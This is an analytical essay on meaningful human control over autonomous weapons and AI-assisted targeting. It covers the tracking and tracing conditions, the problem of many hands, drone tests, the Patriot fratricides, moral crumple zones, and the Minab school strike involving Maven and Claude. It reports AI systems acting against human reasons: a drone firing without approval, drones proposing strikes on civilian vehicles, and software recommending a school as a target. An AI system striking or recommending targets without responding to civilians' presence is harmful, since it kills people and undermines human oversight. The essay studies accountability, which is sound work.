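*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. They apply to the whole system, including its people, and don't require a human at any particular stage. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that people have in the circumstances, such as the presence of civilians. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

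One can test tracking by changing a morally relevant fact and checking whether the action changes, much as Kenton and colleagues test for agents. Suppose a school bus pulls up beside the radar vehicle in the valley. If the munition breaks off the attack, or shows the bus to an operator who can stop the attack in time, the system tracks the bus's presence as a reason to stop. If the attack goes ahead with or without the bus there, the system fails the test, even if a human approved the attack.

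Trabucco's drone fails the tracking condition. It seems to have treated the approaching residential area only as a deadline for firing, when the people there were also a reason for caution. It meets the tracing condition if one person, the planner, knew that the drone might fire without an answer and accepted responsibility for that.

This account doesn't settle what to do when people's reasons conflict. A soldier under fire and a family in the next building want the munition to respond to different things, and requiring it to be "responsive to human reasons" provides no way to rank them. The law ranks some of these reasons, but hard cases remain. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe one from Afghanistan, in which fighters shoot from the roof of an apartment building that may or may not contain civilians. The American soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw,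 and they could not determine which to choose by testing the machine's responsiveness.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that any of these arrangements will last. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she argues that the systems change the people who work in them. Someone who spends a shift approving targets on a screen, at the software's pace, comes to see the job as processing targets. They exercise less and less moral agency, so adding a human to the loop doesn't restore control.

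Some of the evidence supports Schwarz's argument. Holbrook's participants often gave up their own judgement of whether to kill when a robot disagreed. Trabucco adds that an operator might react differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, although the two describe the same situation. But the West Point cadets, who could check the advice, resisted it much better, which suggests that design and training can protect judgement as well as weaken it. Schwarz's argument seems most convincing for systems designed to produce as many targets as possible, because in them every pause to think counts as a delay.

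### When everyone decides a little

Sharkey's account identifies one responsible person. If control is instead spread over designers, reviewers, planners and operators, each can blame the others, which philosophers call *the problem of many hands*. Oktenli cites Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, who lists it among four reasons why accountability is difficult for autonomous weapons. The others are that the law is unsettled, the software is unpredictable, and a commander who commits to using the system has difficulty foreseeing what it will do.

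The usual reply is that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The planner can be fully responsible for allowing the drone to strike in that area, and the designer fully responsible for what it does when nobody responds. Armies have long treated responsibility this way, holding a general responsible for the plan and a gunner for the shot.

This reply works only if the organisation has assigned each decision to someone beforehand. Even then, it leaves a gap when everyone does their own part properly and the harm comes from how the parts fit together. Suppose an analyst correctly records that a target has become a school, and a planner correctly consults the main database, which never receives the analyst's note. Someone has to be answerable for the connection between them. Otherwise the critics are right that spreading control leaves nobody to answer for that failure.

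### Three drone operations

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases across several time zones, in an attack it called Operation Spider's Web. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, which would mean a fan-out of one drone per operator. If so, the planners chose the bases and the date long beforehand, and the pilots made the final choices during the flight. Ukraine's security service has said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along routes people had planned, so the planners' choices mattered more than the pilots' for those drones.

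InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an August article by Katrina Manson, describes a different arrangement, which the company Auterion demonstrated on a farm in Maryland. The operator looked at a picture of an old British tank from the lead drone's camera, chose five points on it and pressed a button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another. The operator chose the target, the aim points and the moment, and the drones chose how to get there. At 20 metres a second, that flight would take ten seconds. An operator who saw someone climb out of the tank would have had to react within that time, and would have needed a way to call the drones off.

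Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that a human commander currently always checks a target the AI finds before a drone strikes, but that the technology can already work without this check. He regards whether to keep the check as a political decision and doesn't want to take part in the debate.

In a Pentagon trial in June, human approval caught a mistake that two earlier limits, on the type of target and the area of operations, had failed to prevent. Drones from companies that the Pentagon didn't name proposed attacks on civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and human commanders refused. An official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert. The commanders knew they were in a test, though, so they may have been more careful than usual.

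In January 2026 a drone over a snowy Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and attacked it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people defined the mission, pressed the start button and kept a pilot on standby, who never intervened. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the AI relied on a map drawn by a human. People chose the area and the limits beforehand, and the software chose the target during the flight. The radio link worked throughout, so the pilot could have intervened and may have decided to let the attack go ahead.

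Van Diggelen and colleagues offer a way to compare these operations by how much is left to the machine. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound leaves more to the machine, and an unmanned ship that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. The researchers want machines to make no moral decisions, but admit that the boundary depends on expert judgement. The Maryland drones are close to the torpedo. The Swedish drone is nearer the unmanned ship, because no person had specified which vehicle to attack.

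The Swedish test took place on an empty range. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July without real-time human oversight. The source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database. If it is accurate, the people who chose the drone's area and target types made the last human decisions in the attack.

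### Air defence and the moral crumple zone

Air defence has the longest record of humans supervising weapons that react in seconds. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't get a wider picture of the air traffic from other units.

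The crew chose to fire, but engineers had earlier chosen very broad criteria for what counted as such a missile, trainers had chosen what to teach, and someone had put the battery into service without its full equipment. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The crew had a minute to decide, longer than Trabucco's 15 seconds, but little information to base the decision on.

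Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer, warned of an incoming ballistic missile, ordered the launchers to be made ready. No one gave an order to fire, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. An investigator who only looked for a human action just before the shot would have found one, but the officer had decided only to ready the launchers.

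Greater human control wouldn't have prevented every such accident. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew, who were in a gunfight with Iranian boats, believed it was descending to attack.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who often had little control over what happened. Her cases include the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic and left a surprised crew with confusing readings.

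Van Diggelen and colleagues explain how a design can produce a moral crumple zone. If a self-driving car hands over control without warning in a difficult situation, the driver is responsible for steering but lacks the time and understanding to do it. Trabucco's operator is in the same position. Trabucco expects public discussion after the strike to focus on the operator, although the operator never gave an answer.

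Conversely, an organisation that blames "the AI" protects the people who bought it, connected it to old data and decided how fast to work. Both kinds of blame appeared after an American missile hit a school in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The strike was probably not an autonomous weapon attack by the definition in the UN expert group's report, since software seems to have supported a decision that people formally made.

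The same mission concluded, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the adjacent naval compound. The US government rejects the mission's report. If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile worked as intended, and the question is why the building was on a list of targets.

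Part of the explanation for the Minab school strike dates back years. The school and the base once shared a compound, which an American database listed as military. By 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pictures from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

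Accounts differ about what happened next. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. His sources said that human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, but this describes usual practice and isn't evidence that anyone looked again at this building. They blamed the people who built the list and thought that AI might have caught the error.

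Later reports attributed a larger role to software. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, recommended the school as a target. This can be consistent with Albergotti's account, because a program can recommend an entry that a person made years earlier. Reports also differ on what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported in March that it helped identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets.

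The most important disagreement is over whether the software warned its users about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". According to American coverage summarised by 凤凰网, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. If people saw the alerts and dismissed them, they made a decision and should explain it. If they relied on a check that the software didn't perform, nobody decided to skip it, because each side assumed it was the other's job. Both may have happened in different offices.

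After the strike on an Iranian school, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's investigation. This shows that someone could have assigned the check to software, though it doesn't prove that the functions' absence caused the strike.

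David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) had demanded in March that military targeting decisions never rest solely on automated recommendations. If Petraeus is right, a human click may have formally met that demand while the outdated entry determined the result. Tracking describes the failure better, because the building had visibly been a school for years and neither the people nor the software responded to that fact.

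A mistake in choosing the target is not in itself a legal excuse. Lawfare argues that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could violate the law of war, and that individuals who were reckless enough may be guilty of a war crime. It also calls for investigators to consider the cuts to the offices meant to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reported that one such team, at Central Command, had shrunk from ten people to one, although the military refilled a handful of the posts for the campaign. Whoever ordered those cuts knew nothing about Minab, but made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so how much each cause contributed remains uncertain.

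### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer assessing a weapon before its use, or an investigator afterwards, can begin by asking who is responsible for each decision in the opening table. For a target list, that means naming the person who last confirmed each entry, with the date and the evidence. In Minab, this would have revealed an entry that no one had properly checked for years. One person should also answer for the connections between systems, and another for the pace of the campaign. The people named have to be able to explain their decisions, because merely entering someone's name on a form would create another crumple zone.

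Next, the reviewer can find out whether each person has the time and information to refuse. A useful benchmark is how long a careful colleague would take to do the same check, as it was for the drone company's supervisor. Planted errors can show whether people catch mistakes. The reviewer can also ask when someone last refused a target and what happened to them, because operators who have to justify every refusal but no approvals will learn to approve.

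The pace of attacks also needs a limit. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. If each target needs a fresh half-hour check by one person, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of ten could check 160 in a day. People could do most of this work months before a war for fixed sites such as the compound in Minab. The number of qualified reviewers should limit the number of attacks on targets that appear during the fighting. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

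Records should cover a system's inputs as well as its outputs. An output log for Minab might show only that the site was a listed target, that someone approved it and that the missile hit it. A record of the inputs would also show how old the satellite picture was and which databases the software had searched. Oktenli recommends recording the probability the system attached to each judgement, the factors behind it, the timing of each step, and whether the sensors agreed. He also wants a separate duty to check that the incoming data are true. People whose conduct the record may expose should not be able to edit it.

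Finally, the reviewer should ask what the weapon does when it loses contact, and who chose that behaviour. It may turn back, wait, or continue with its last instructions. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian operators who confirm targets for several drones at once and keep the final decision. Fink and Westlake also warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications fail. They help develop such software, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. If a weapon that continues alone loses contact on three missions in ten, its operators can promise to approve every attack only on the other seven. Such a weapon needs tighter limits on area and time than one that somebody can still recall.
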